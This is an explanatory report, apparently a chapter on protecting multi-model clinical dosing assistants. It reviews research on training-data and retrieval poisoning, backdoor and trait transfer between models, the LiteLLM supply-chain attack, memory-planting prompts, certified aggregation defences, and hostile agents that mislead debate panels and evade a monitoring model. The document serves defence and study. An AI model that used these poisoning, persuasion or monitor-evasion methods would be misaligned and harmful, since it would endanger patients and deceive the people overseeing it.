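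Inspecting the training data would probably not reveal the problem. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from a teacher model's paraphrases of ordinary text. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18 points when it contradicted the preference.

Researchers disagree about whether such traits can pass between models with different bases. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo, an open model from a different developer, and found no transfer in either direction. After a Qwen student was trained on numbers generated by an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats, 1.2% of its answers named cats, compared with 2.0% before. Feng and colleagues, however, found weak transfer between bases. The evidence so far suggests that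 a clinic can reduce this risk considerably by choosing channels with different bases.

The way a vendor trains its model also affects whether an attack spreads to it. Feng and colleagues trained student models on about 25,800 number sequences generated by a teacher model that favoured cats. When they adjusted all of a student's weights freely, it named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When they used the most restricted form of low-rank adaptation, which allows only simple changes to the weights, it did so 87% of the time. Vendors who adapt an open model on a small budget often use low-rank adaptation because it is cheap, so they may be especially exposed if their training text comes from a compromised copy of the same model. These experiments concern favourite animals, though, and a change to a drug dose that appears only under certain conditions may be harder to pass on.

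### Inputs that mislead several models

An attacker can also mislead a model without tampering with it, for example by putting a deceptive passage in a patient's notes. A passage that works on one model may also work on others. Mansurov and colleagues cite research by Angell and colleagues on jailbreaks, inputs that make a model ignore its safety rules. A jailbreak written for one model was more likely to work on another if the two represented text internally in similar ways. Distillation made jailbreaks more likely to transfer, even when the training data was harmless. A teacher model and its student can therefore share a weakness even if nobody tampered with either.

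On a panel of three models, a passage that always misleads the first has the same effect as one compromised channel. If it also has an independent 30% chance of misleading each of the other two, it defeats a majority vote 51% of the time and a unanimity rule 9% of the time.

An attacker who can download the same models can test passages in private, then use one that misleads at least two of the three. Using models that outsiders can't download makes this harder, although an attacker may still be able to test passages through an ordinary account. A published dosing formula is a stronger safeguard because it takes only numbers, such as age, weight and INR. The wording of the notes can't affect it, though a false number could.

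### One gateway for many models

Models with nothing in common can still fail together if their answers pass through the same software. LiteLLM is a free software package that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* puts its downloads at around 97 million a month. On 24 March 2026, a group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main site for distributing Python software.

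The malicious code stole passwords and access keys. In *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, Willison (2026) explains that installing the second version was enough to run the code, even if no program used the package. PyPI blocked the package within a few hours. A bug in the code helped expose the attackers. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*, it kept starting new processes until the machine crashed. Comparitech reported an estimate that the attackers had already stolen about 500,000 credentials.

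This attack stole credentials rather than changing medical advice, but it reached software that advice passes through. The first malicious version had its code in the file that runs LiteLLM's proxy server, which forwards requests to the models. An attacker who could run code there could probably have rewritten the answers from every model behind it. The stolen keys might also have given access to a clinic's other systems, including the program that compares the answers.

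Adding more models behind the same gateway would not have helped, because the gateway is a shared cause of failure, like the one that kept the risk above a minimum in the earlier calculation. A clinic could instead connect to at least one channel without the gateway, and update its channels on different days. Waiting a week before installing new versions would have avoided both malicious releases, but it would also leave known security faults unpatched for longer.

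Similar risks arise where models are stored and run. De Muri and colleagues point out that model-sharing platforms make it easy to distribute malicious models. If a clinic downloads two models from one platform, or runs both with one cloud company, an intruder there might be able to alter both. The clinic could detect a replaced file by comparing each download with a fingerprint that its developer publishes elsewhere, but this would not detect a backdoor in the developer's original file.

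### Independence by construction

A clinic can rarely verify that two vendors used different training data, but whoever trains the models can guarantee that the data differs. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate shards and trains one model on each. A fixed rule assigns each record to a shard based only on its contents, so planting one record can't move any others to a different shard. Each model gets one vote, and the option with the most votes wins.

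A planted record enters only one shard, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 180 models vote to keep a patient's dose and 50 vote to raise it. In the worst case, one planted record moves a vote from "keep" to "raise", making the count 179 to 51 and reducing the lead by two. After 65 such records, the vote is tied at 115 each. The decision therefore withstands 65 planted records if "keep" wins ties and 64 if "raise" does. In general, the number of records it withstands is

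⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋,

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. With more than two options, the lowest result for any rival applies.

Adding or removing a record counts as one change. Altering a record counts as two, because the old version leaves one shard and the new version may enter another. The guarantee holds however the attacker designs the records, and it doesn't depend on anyone detecting them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors, if the attacker must poison training data to install them. Using three commercial models provides no such guarantee, because one web page that all three companies collect could change all three votes.

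Splitting the data lowers accuracy, because each model learns from only a fraction of it. Levine and Feizi measured this on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and 50,000 small photographs. The last column shows how many planted or removed images the vote could withstand for at least half of the test images.

| Training images | Shards | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
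|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

The guarantee can never exceed half the number of shards, so a large guarantee requires many models. For the digits, which are easy to learn, using 3,000 shards instead of 1,200 improved the guarantee somewhat but reduced accuracy slightly. For the photographs, dividing the data further reduced both the guarantee and the accuracy.

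Warfarin data would be hard to protect in this way. The attack by Müller and colleagues added planted records equal to 2% of the data, or about 114 in a dataset of 5,700 patients. Even if every model would otherwise agree, withstanding 114 planted records would take at least 228 shards, with only 25 patients in each.

A clinic network could get more from the method by assigning records to shards according to who supplied them. Suppose it divided the 59 contributors among 15 shards, with about 380 patients in each, and had the models vote on dose ranges. A dishonest contributor could then change only one of the 15 votes, however many records it planted, and any decision with a lead of at least three votes would be safe. This would work only if one contributor could not pose as several.

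Later researchers have tried to get stronger guarantees from the same amount of data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each record in several models according to a fixed pattern. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) considers attackers who change only training labels. It calculates how many changes each model can withstand, instead of assuming that one is always enough to flip a vote, and gets stronger guarantees from few shards. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, no defence can improve on Deep Partition Aggregation by more than a constant factor, provided that each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data.

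*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the method to language models. Written answers are harder to protect than single choices because each word depends on the words before it, so one changed vote can alter the rest of the answer. Requiring every word to stay the same would also be too strict, because the same advice can often be reworded without harm. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also calculate how many training examples an attacker would have to change to produce a particular harmful output. A clinic could use this to estimate how much poisoning it would take to make an assistant recommend 72 mg.

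In tests, the voting method gave guarantees for software agents' commands even when an attacker had modified up to 0.5% of the training data. In practical backdoor attacks, it reduced the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. Every answer requires votes from all the models, which makes the system slow. Training only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee. The guarantee covers only the data that the developer divides into shards, so if every model starts from the same open base, a backdoor in the base weights can affect every model's vote.

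## What if every channel reads the same poisoned source?

Many assistants search the web or a database before they answer, so a panel of unrelated models may all read the same page. An attacker who plants a false dosing table there can mislead every channel without altering any model. This form of data poisoning is called retrieval poisoning. Unlike tampering with training data, it can take effect as soon as the page appears.

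Suppose the search returns a poisoned page for 10% of a clinic's questions. The table shows how often the clinic would receive the attacker's dose, depending on how likely the models are to repeat what they read. It assumes that models reading the same page repeat the dose independently of each other, and that an attacker would have to poison separate sources independently.

| Chance that a model repeats the poisoned advice | One model | Majority of three, same source | Majority of three, separate sources |
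|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 9.7% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 3% | 2.2% | 0.3% |

When a poisoned page is convincing, three models that all read it do slightly worse than one model alone. Using different models helps only if most of them reject what the page says.

### When nothing contradicts the document

In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested how readily models reject a false document. The AI agents in the study look for security flaws in software and consult write-ups by other researchers. The team wrote false write-ups in the usual style and gave them to agents built on three companies' models, with no reliable evidence to contradict them. Claude followed the false advice in all five tasks it attempted, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini did so in all nine of theirs. A vote among the three would have been wrong on every task they all attempted.

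The results changed when the models had other evidence. Park and colleagues wrote false claims about 11 real software flaws and tested them on Claude Opus 4.6. It rejected all three claims about well-documented flaws, such as Log4Shell, but accepted seven of the eight about flaws that became public after its training data ended. It rejected the eighth, about the database Redis, because it had enough information about how Redis works. An older Claude model had accepted the same claim.

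Park and colleagues conclude that an agent rejects a false claim when it can refute the claim from the program's code or from what it learned in training. The agent can rarely refute a claim about how an outside component behaves at runtime. They sorted the claims partly by whether the models had accepted them, so this explanation describes their results better than it predicts new ones.

Two defences worked when better evidence was available. Telling the agent to separate claims it could check from claims it couldn't reduced acceptance from 100% to zero or nearly zero in five tasks. Retrieving several documents also reduced acceptance substantially if some were correct, although Park and colleagues give no figure. It didn't help when no correct document existed.

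An attacker could respond by planting several false documents in the sources that support each other. Park and colleagues describe this response but did not test it. Each of their write-ups took 30 to 60 minutes to produce, so ten would take one person about a day at most.

In a clinic, many guidelines and the models' training data would contradict a false page about ordinary warfarin dosing, but there might be nothing to contradict a false page about how warfarin interacts with a newly approved drug. The risk is therefore greatest on the questions for which the clinic most needs an assistant that can look things up.

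### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known case of suspected flooding is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites run from Moscow. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, said ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in about a third of their answers in a test. *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025) reports that the test used 15 false narratives.

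*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Misinformation Review in October 2025, reported a much lower figure. The researchers gave 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeating each prompt four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland.

| | NewsGuard | *LLMs grooming or data voids?* |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2025 | April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false narratives | 13 prompts: 5 adapted from NewsGuard, 5 on other obscure claims, 3 on widely debunked claims |
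| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% (21 of 416) |
| Answers that cited a Pravda site | Not compared | 8% (34 of 416) |

The choice of prompts probably explains part of the difference. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes three kinds of prompt: an innocent question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from someone who wants to spread it. The Harvard study objects that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. NewsGuard calls its hostile prompts "a feature, not a bug", because some real users have an agenda. The innocent questions would be most relevant to a clinic, since a doctor isn't trying to get a false answer.

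The Harvard study also accuses NewsGuard of counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to warn against it, and of not publishing its full prompts or scoring rules. If the first accusation is right, the 33% is too high. But the 5% average includes three claims that reputable media had already debunked, and it hides a large difference between products. Gemini 2.5 Flash supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers and accounted for about 14 of the 21 answers that did so. Both figures come from questions about known falsehoods, so neither measures how often an ordinary user would receive false information.

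The researchers also disagree about the cause. NewsGuard suspects "grooming", in which propagandists flood the web so that chatbots absorb their claims. The Harvard study attributes the problem to data voids, which are topics with little reliable coverage. Of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from the study's own prompts about obscure claims. Prompts about the three widely debunked claims produced none. The study argues that successful grooming would have produced citations for all kinds of prompts.

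That argument is weaker than it looks, because a sensible attacker would choose obscure topics where nobody has published a correction. The same planted page can therefore fill a data void and be part of a grooming campaign. The study acknowledges that somebody may create a data void deliberately. It also found only four answers that used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so it is unclear where the chatbot got the claim in the other 17.

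Both explanations are a problem for a panel of models. The Harvard researchers noticed that several chatbots supported false claims in response to the same prompts, and took this as a sign that the chatbots weren't simply making things up. If so, a vote among chatbots from different companies would have missed some of these errors.

### What later audits found

NewsGuard's August 2025 audit found that chatbots were repeating false claims about twice as often as a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the increase to chatbots declining fewer questions and being able to search the web, changes that also made them more useful. The Decoder reports that six of the ten chatbots presented the same invented story about the speaker of Moldova's parliament as fact, so the false story could have won a vote among the ten.

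The Decoder also reports that blocking known bad sites can fail to keep out their material. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda websites in March 2025 but then began citing the Pravda network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK.

In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That audit covered ten false claims in the general news, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 33% for Pravda's claims. In a separate test of false claims from Chinese state media and pro-China accounts, NewsGuard found that the same products did worse in Mandarin than in English. Differences in the available pages or in the training data may explain this.

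NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) reports a more encouraging result. NPR worked with NewsGuard researchers to test chatbots on 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but some of the AI summaries that appear above search results called for more caution. The audits used different questions, so they don't establish a trend. The NPR result suggests that two products can both search the web but handle what they find quite differently.

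### One trick for many assistants

Some assistants keep a memory, a set of notes about the user that they read in later conversations. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant advertising in these notes. A company's website has a button labelled "Summarize with AI", which opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

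Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, mostly by examining links in emails. The links targeted assistants including Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. Every case involved a real business rather than a criminal group, and some promoted health or financial advice. Free software produces the buttons, so adding one takes little skill.

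Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and says their effect varied between assistants and over time. The finding still shows that one attack can target many products with little extra effort. The instruction is an ordinary English sentence, so the attacker can reuse it for any assistant that has a memory and accepts prepared questions. The attacker only has to change the address at the start of the link.

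Each link opens one assistant, so a single click wouldn't compromise a whole panel. The danger is greater if the clinic's software sends the same web page to every assistant, because the page can contain a hidden instruction to remember something. A planted memory could also undermine a comparison of sources, since an assistant that remembers one website as authoritative might prefer it even when nine other pages disagree.

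The clinic can prevent most of this by switching off memory on any assistant it uses for dosing, so nothing from one conversation carries over to the next. Microsoft advises security staff to search email for links that open an AI assistant and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

### Answering from each document separately

An assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds relevant passages and normally puts them all into one prompt, so a single malicious passage can override the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with ten passages, one of them malicious. The attacks succeeded between 37% and 100% of the time.

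Their defence, RobustRAG, asks the model to answer from each passage separately, so a bad passage can affect only one answer. For multiple-choice questions, the answers then go to a majority vote. For short written answers, one version works as follows:

1. The program discards any answer that says "I don't know".
2. It counts how many of the remaining answers contain each keyword.
3. It keeps the keywords that appear in at least three answers or a fifth of the answers, whichever is fewer.
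4. The model writes a final answer from those keywords, without seeing the passages again.

Suppose nine pages recommend 30 mg of warfarin and one poisoned page recommends 72 mg. The program keeps only keywords that appear in at least a fifth of the answers, so it drops "72". If two of the ten pages are poisoned, "72" survives, and the model has to choose between the two doses. "72" also survives if only five pages give an answer and one of them is poisoned. The defence is therefore weaker in a data void, where few pages answer the question. A higher threshold would exclude more false keywords, but also more true ones.

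One passage can add at most one to each keyword's count, so Xiang and colleagues can list every set of keywords that an attacker could cause to survive and check the model's final answer for each. If all the answers are correct, nothing the attacker writes in that passage can make the result wrong. With one bad passage in ten, this guarantee covered 69 to 71% of multiple-choice questions but only 26 to 38% of questions with short answers. Actual attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time, including on questions without a guarantee. The guarantee disappeared when half the passages were malicious.

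Because the multiple-choice result was better, a clinic could ask whether to raise, lower or keep the dose instead of asking for a number. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary assistant, which would matter little for a weekly prescription.

Later systems are designed to keep more of the information in the passages. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a separate answer from each passage. A second model marks the pairs of answers that contradict each other, and the program finds the largest group without a contradiction. If two groups are equally large, it picks the one whose passages the search engine ranked higher. The assistant then uses the full text of the chosen passages, which helps with longer answers. In a test of writing biographies with one attacked passage, GPT-4o-mini scored 78 to 79 out of 100 with this method and 60 to 61 with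 RobustRAG.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares small groups of passages instead of single ones. It represents the meaning of each group as a list of numbers, finds the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the groups, and takes the group at the centre. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each passage changes the internal state of a separate language model, and discards passages whose effect differs from that of most others.

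| Defence | Result in tests | What the guarantee requires |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | Attacks succeeded 0–15% of the time with one bad passage in ten | Enough useful passages to outnumber the bad ones clearly |
| ReliabilityRAG | 60–65% accuracy on general questions with one bad passage in ten, compared with 31–41% without a defence (GPT-4o-mini) | At most a fifth of passages bad, or just under half if the program detects every contradiction correctly |
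| PRA-RAG | Attacks succeeded 1% of the time, with 71% accuracy, on one dataset with a fifth of passages bad | More than half of all groups free of bad passages |
| RAGSentinel | Attacks succeeded 3–11% of the time with one bad passage in ten | Fewer than half of passages bad, and a measurable difference between true and false ones |

PRA-RAG's guarantee requires more than a majority of clean passages. Ten passages form 45 pairs, and a pair is clean only if both of its passages are. If two passages are bad, 28 pairs (62%) are clean. If three are bad, only 21 pairs (47%) are clean, and the guarantee no longer applies even though seven of the ten passages are clean.

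Quan and colleagues also retested RobustRAG. Attacks on it succeeded 3 to 18% of the time on two sets of questions, but 19 to 40% of the time on a third, HotpotQA. Questions in HotpotQA often require facts from more than one document, and RobustRAG handles them poorly because it answers from each document separately. RAGSentinel did better under attack but sometimes reduced accuracy when there was no attack, in one case from 86% to 72%. With RAGSentinel, the attacker's answer became more common than the correct one once four or more of the ten passages were bad.

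### Counting origins instead of pages

All four defences treat each passage as a separate piece of evidence, so a falsehood that an attacker publishes on six websites counts six times. Axios reports that Pravda's sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, so the number of those sites carrying a claim is a poor measure of how many independent sources support it.

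A safer method would trace pages to their origin and count each origin once. Suppose a search returns six pages that recommend 72 mg, all copied from one publisher, and four that recommend 30 mg, from three separate medical bodies. Counting pages favours 72 mg by six to four, but counting origins favours 30 mg by three to one. Putting all of one contributor's patient records into a single shard follows the same principle.

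A program could group pages that have the same owner, cite the same source, appeared at about the same time, or share unusual wording and mistakes. It would also group reliable pages, since many hospitals copy a national guideline. The hospitals' agreement shows that the guideline exists and that they trust it, but it doesn't independently confirm the dose.

Attackers can hide these connections by registering websites under different names and having a language model reword each copy. NewsGuard says many of Pravda's articles are already AI-generated, and Copilot's switch to VK posts shows how easily the same material can return at another address. Tracing therefore gives only an upper limit on the number of independent sources, because pages that look separate may still have a common origin.

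The clinic can avoid much of this investigation by choosing its sources in advance. One channel could read the national guideline and another the hospital's own protocol, each from a separately stored copy, while a third uses a published dosing formula. An attacker would then have to alter particular documents instead of adding new ones to the web. But Park and colleagues point out that an assistant limited to established sources is less useful for new problems, which those sources may not yet cover.

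None of these methods helps when every channel must use the same doubtful file. If a forged referral letter leaves out the patient's amiodarone, all the assistants and the formula may recommend too high a dose. The clinic has to check the drug list with another source, such as the patient or the pharmacy.

### Checking text against the physical world

Evidence that doesn't come from documents is harder to flood. Missile warning systems apply this idea by requiring both infrared and radar detection. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) tests a similar approach with data from an uncrewed boat near Plymouth, England. The system compares the boat's camera and radar with AIS, the radio signal that ships use to broadcast their identity and position.

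The system's confidence that a ship is real rises if the sensors detect it in the same place and falls if an expected detection is missing. The system also compares sizes. An attacker might broadcast a false AIS signal for an oil tanker and place a buoy there to create a radar echo, but the echo would be far too small for a tanker.

The table shows the system's error when attackers tried to make it detect objects that weren't there. An error of 0 means it assigned a 0% probability to the false objects being real, and an error of 1 means it assigned a 100% probability.

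| Attack | Without cross-checks | With cross-checks | Best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading pattern aimed at the camera model | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Altered pixels that imitate radar and AIS detections | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| One false radar or AIS signal | 0.51 | 0.00 | None |
| Three false signals | 0.64 | 0.51 | None |
| Five false signals | 0.62 | 0.44 | None |

The cross-checks eliminated the error when the attack produced a single false detection that no other sensor supported. They helped much less when the attack produced several false signals, probably because false radar and AIS detections could appear to confirm each other. Walter and colleagues did not test poisoned models, but they expect radar would expose a camera model with a backdoor that makes it mistake a buoy for a tanker.

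The result for altered pixels also depends on a shared component. The system combines the camera, radar and AIS displays into one image, which three separate AI models read. An attacker who can change its pixels can create false radar and AIS detections together, even though the sensors are working properly. Compressing the image worked better than the cross-checks here because it blurred the attacker's changes, but it can also remove small, distant ships.

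For warfarin, the INR blood test is physical evidence that no web page can change. If an assistant recommends doubling the dose for a patient whose INR is already 3.5, the test result is a strong reason not to, whatever the on-screen guidelines appear to advise. The clinic should get that result directly from the laboratory or the testing device. If it reaches the doctor only through the software that delivers the assistant's answer, an intruder in that software could change both.

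## What happens when a hostile model takes part in the discussion?

So far, each channel has answered alone, and the adjudicator has then compared the answers. Many systems let the models discuss the question first. In the usual format, called multi-agent debate, several models answer a question separately, read each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. After a few rounds, the final answers go to a vote. Developers hope the models will correct each other's mistakes.

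A clinic could let its dosing assistants discuss a case by showing each one what the others recommended and asking it to reconsider. A compromised assistant could then change the honest assistants' votes as well as cast its own. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system.

Discussion can also help, so the question is how much it must repair to make up for what it spoils. In the earlier panel of one compromised channel and two honest ones that are each right 90% of the time, a vote without discussion is right for 81% of patients, and the honest channels split on another 18%. Let a be the chance that discussion makes at least one honest channel abandon the right answer when both had it, and let c be the chance that it brings both to the right answer after a split. Leaving aside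 the 1% of patients for whom both start out wrong, the panel is now right for

0.81 × (1 − a) + 0.18 × c

of patients. This is an improvement only if c is more than 4.5 times a. If the compromised channel spoils one in ten of the cases that both honest channels had right, discussion must repair more than 45% of the splits. For honest channels that are right 99% of the time, c must be almost 50 times a, so the better the channels are, the less they have to gain from talking.

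### One hostile member among three

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how a single panel member changes the answers of the others. Three models answered each question separately and then revised their answers in four further rounds. In the first set of experiments, the panel was either three copies of one model, or two copies and an outside peer from a different model family, which was either honest or hostile. The hostile peer was told to argue briefly and confidently for a plausible wrong answer chosen in advance, and had no other power over the debate.

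The main measure is the harmful-revision rate, which is the share of wrong answers among those that honest agents change after first reading their peers. It includes changes from one wrong answer to another. The table shows results for two copies of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B on hard mathematics problems, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the outside peer. The Llama agents began with about 44% of their answers right.

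| Third member | Changed to a right answer | Changed to a wrong answer | Harmful-revision rate | Right after the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Llama | 1.3% | 11.0% | 89% | 42% |
| Honest outside peer | 27.3% | 14.8% | 35% | 71% |
| Hostile outside peer | 4.4% | 39.8% | 90% | 22% |

The hostile outside peer halved the Llama agents' accuracy by the last round and more than tripled the share of all answers that changed to a wrong one. The harmful-revision rate, which was already 89% without the peer, barely reflects this damage. It covers only the answers that changed, and the agents changed far more answers when the peer was there.

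The effects were smaller in other tests. For OpenAI's gpt-4.1 on the same problems, the harmful-revision rate was 74% without an outside peer, 59% with an honest one and 76% with a hostile one. Final accuracy was 75%, 81% and 75%, respectively. On GSM8K, a set of easier arithmetic problems, Nilayam and colleagues used a very small Llama model with a small Gemma model as the outside peer. In the same order, the harmful-revision rates were 84%, 75% and 87%, and final accuracy was 40%, 44% and 33%.

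### The break-even chance that a new peer is hostile

A clinic that adds a peer from another vendor doesn't know whether somebody has compromised it. Suppose the chance of that is q. Call the drop in the harmful-revision rate from an honest peer the bonus, and the rise from a hostile peer the penalty. On average, the new peer lowers the rate if

(1 − q) × bonus > q × penalty,

which means that q must be below

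bonus / (bonus + penalty).

For the Llama panel, the bonus is 53.9 percentage points and the penalty 0.9, so the break-even chance that a new peer is hostile is 53.9 / 54.8, or 98.4%. Taken literally, this means a clinic should add a peer that is almost certainly hostile. The result is absurd because the harmful-revision rate was already so close to its maximum that a hostile peer could barely raise it.

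The same formula gives more believable results when final accuracy replaces the harmful-revision rate. An honest peer raised the Llama agents' accuracy by 29.3 points and a hostile one lowered it by 20.0, so the break-even chance that the peer is hostile is 59%. Nilayam and colleagues note that their figures give equal weight to gaining and losing a right answer, and that a cautious user would accept less risk. The last column below counts each lost right answer five times.

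| Honest agents | Break-even, harmful-revision rate | Break-even, final accuracy | Final accuracy, losses counted five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 98.4% | 59% | 23% |
| gpt-4.1, hard mathematics | 87.6% | 96% | 81% |
| Small Llama, GSM8K | 76.5% | 34% | 9% |

Even the lowest of these is above the 5% chance of compromise in the earlier examples, so an outside peer is probably worth adding if a clinic has already decided to let its models debate. But all these figures compare one debate with another, and they leave out the hostile peer's own vote. They don't show that debating is better than voting on separate answers.

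### An honest outsider in a compromised panel

The second set of experiments started with a panel of two honest agents and one hostile agent, all copies of the same model. Nilayam and colleagues then replaced one of the honest agents with an honest outside peer. The useful measure here is the flip rate, which is how often at least one honest agent ended up wrong on a question that all of them first got right.

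| Honest agents | No hostile member | Hostile member | Hostile member and honest outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| gpt-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| gpt-4.1, SciBench (science problems) | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The flip rate is *a* in the formula at the start of this section. With a flip rate of 30.8% and honest channels that are right 90% of the time, a panel would lose 25 percentage points of accuracy. Repairing every split would recover only 18 of those points.

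Part of the drop from 30.8% to 6.1% comes from how the rate is calculated, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that an honest outsider protects the others. In the last column, the honest agents are one Llama and the outsider, so a steady outsider lowers the rate even if it has no effect on the Llama. If the two Llamas in the middle column flipped independently, each would have flipped 16.8% of the time. Replacing one with a model that never flips would then lower the rate to 16.8% without protecting the other, which would explain more than half of the drop. The outsider could account for the rest by protecting the remaining Llama, but the paper gives no separate flip rate for it.

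For gpt-4.1 on mathematics, the hostile member seemed to make no difference, and the drop from 9.1% to 5.4% is small enough to be partly chance. Panels with and without a hostile member got the same number of answers right, but 78 answers were right only without it and 78 only with it. The hostile member misled the honest agents on some problems and stopped them from talking themselves out of a right answer on others. A clinic that tracked only its overall accuracy would miss an attack that changed which patients got the wrong dose but not how many.

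### Difference or ability?

Nilayam and colleagues attribute the benefit to heterogeneity, meaning that the outsider came from a different model family, but the outsider may simply have been better at mathematics. The Llama agents' accuracy rose from 44% to 70% after they read its answers once, which would be hard to explain if the outsider were no better than they were. The benefit was much smaller for gpt-4.1, which started at 76% and had less to learn. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it didn't test a stronger model from the same family or an equally able one from another.

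If ability explains the result, a clinic with one clearly better model would gain more by replacing its weak models than by having them debate the strong one.

The honest agents in these experiments were also old models, and newer ones seem harder to mislead. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran debates among five agents, three of which colluded on the same wrong answer. A sixth model, the orchestrator, handed out the task and wrote the final answer. When all the models were gpt-4o, the attack overturned 28.3% of the answers that the system otherwise got right. With GPT-5 it overturned 6.9%, and with GPT-6 Astra 3.3%. Each rate comes from fewer than 100 questions, and the improvement may be due as much to the newer orchestrators as to the newer agents.

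Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, found similar steadiness in panels that included GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8. After debating political and social questions, the models kept their original choice in 92 to 97% of comparisons. But those questions have no correct answer, and no model was trying to mislead the others.

### An attacker that learns

The hostile peer in the experiments by Nilayam and colleagues followed fixed instructions and didn't adapt to its audience. Its errors were also easy to check because the questions had definite mathematical answers. In a smaller test, the researchers varied its message from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation. The flip rate stayed between 5% and 10% with no clear trend, so the presence of a confident wrong answer may have mattered more than the argument for it.

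A more capable attacker can do much more harm through argument. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a hostile member on records of how the honest agents respond. It cut their accuracy from 69% to 25%, while the best earlier attack cut it to 43%. A monitoring model that read the debates identified the hostile member only 13% of the time.

Three existing defences that filter or weigh incoming messages raised accuracy under attack to between 32% and 46%. Training the honest agents to keep the answers they would have given without the attacker restored it to 69%. Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the attacker against the hardened agents, so the defence may be weaker than this result suggests. The honest agents were all copies of the same small model. An attacker might find it harder to learn to manipulate a panel of different models, but nobody has tested this attack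 on one.

### Debate compared with a plain vote

Most of the evidence suggests that debate doesn't greatly improve decisions even when nobody is attacking, which weakens the case for a clinic to accept the extra risk. *Debate or Vote* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which discussion doesn't change each agent's expected correctness from round to round, so nearly all the benefit comes from the majority vote.

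In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared votes taken before and after debate, using three copies of one model at a time. On questions with known answers, the vote after three rounds of debate was 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the vote on first answers. In a control, each agent reconsidered its own answer for three rounds without seeing the others' answers. The share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 points higher with debate than in this control.

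Longer debates removed nearly all of the agents' independence. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, three agents provided only 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reconsidered alone. By then, 94% to 99% of these debating panels had become unanimous. A clinic that escalated only the disagreements left after such a debate would send the pharmacist almost none of the cases on which its assistants initially disagreed.

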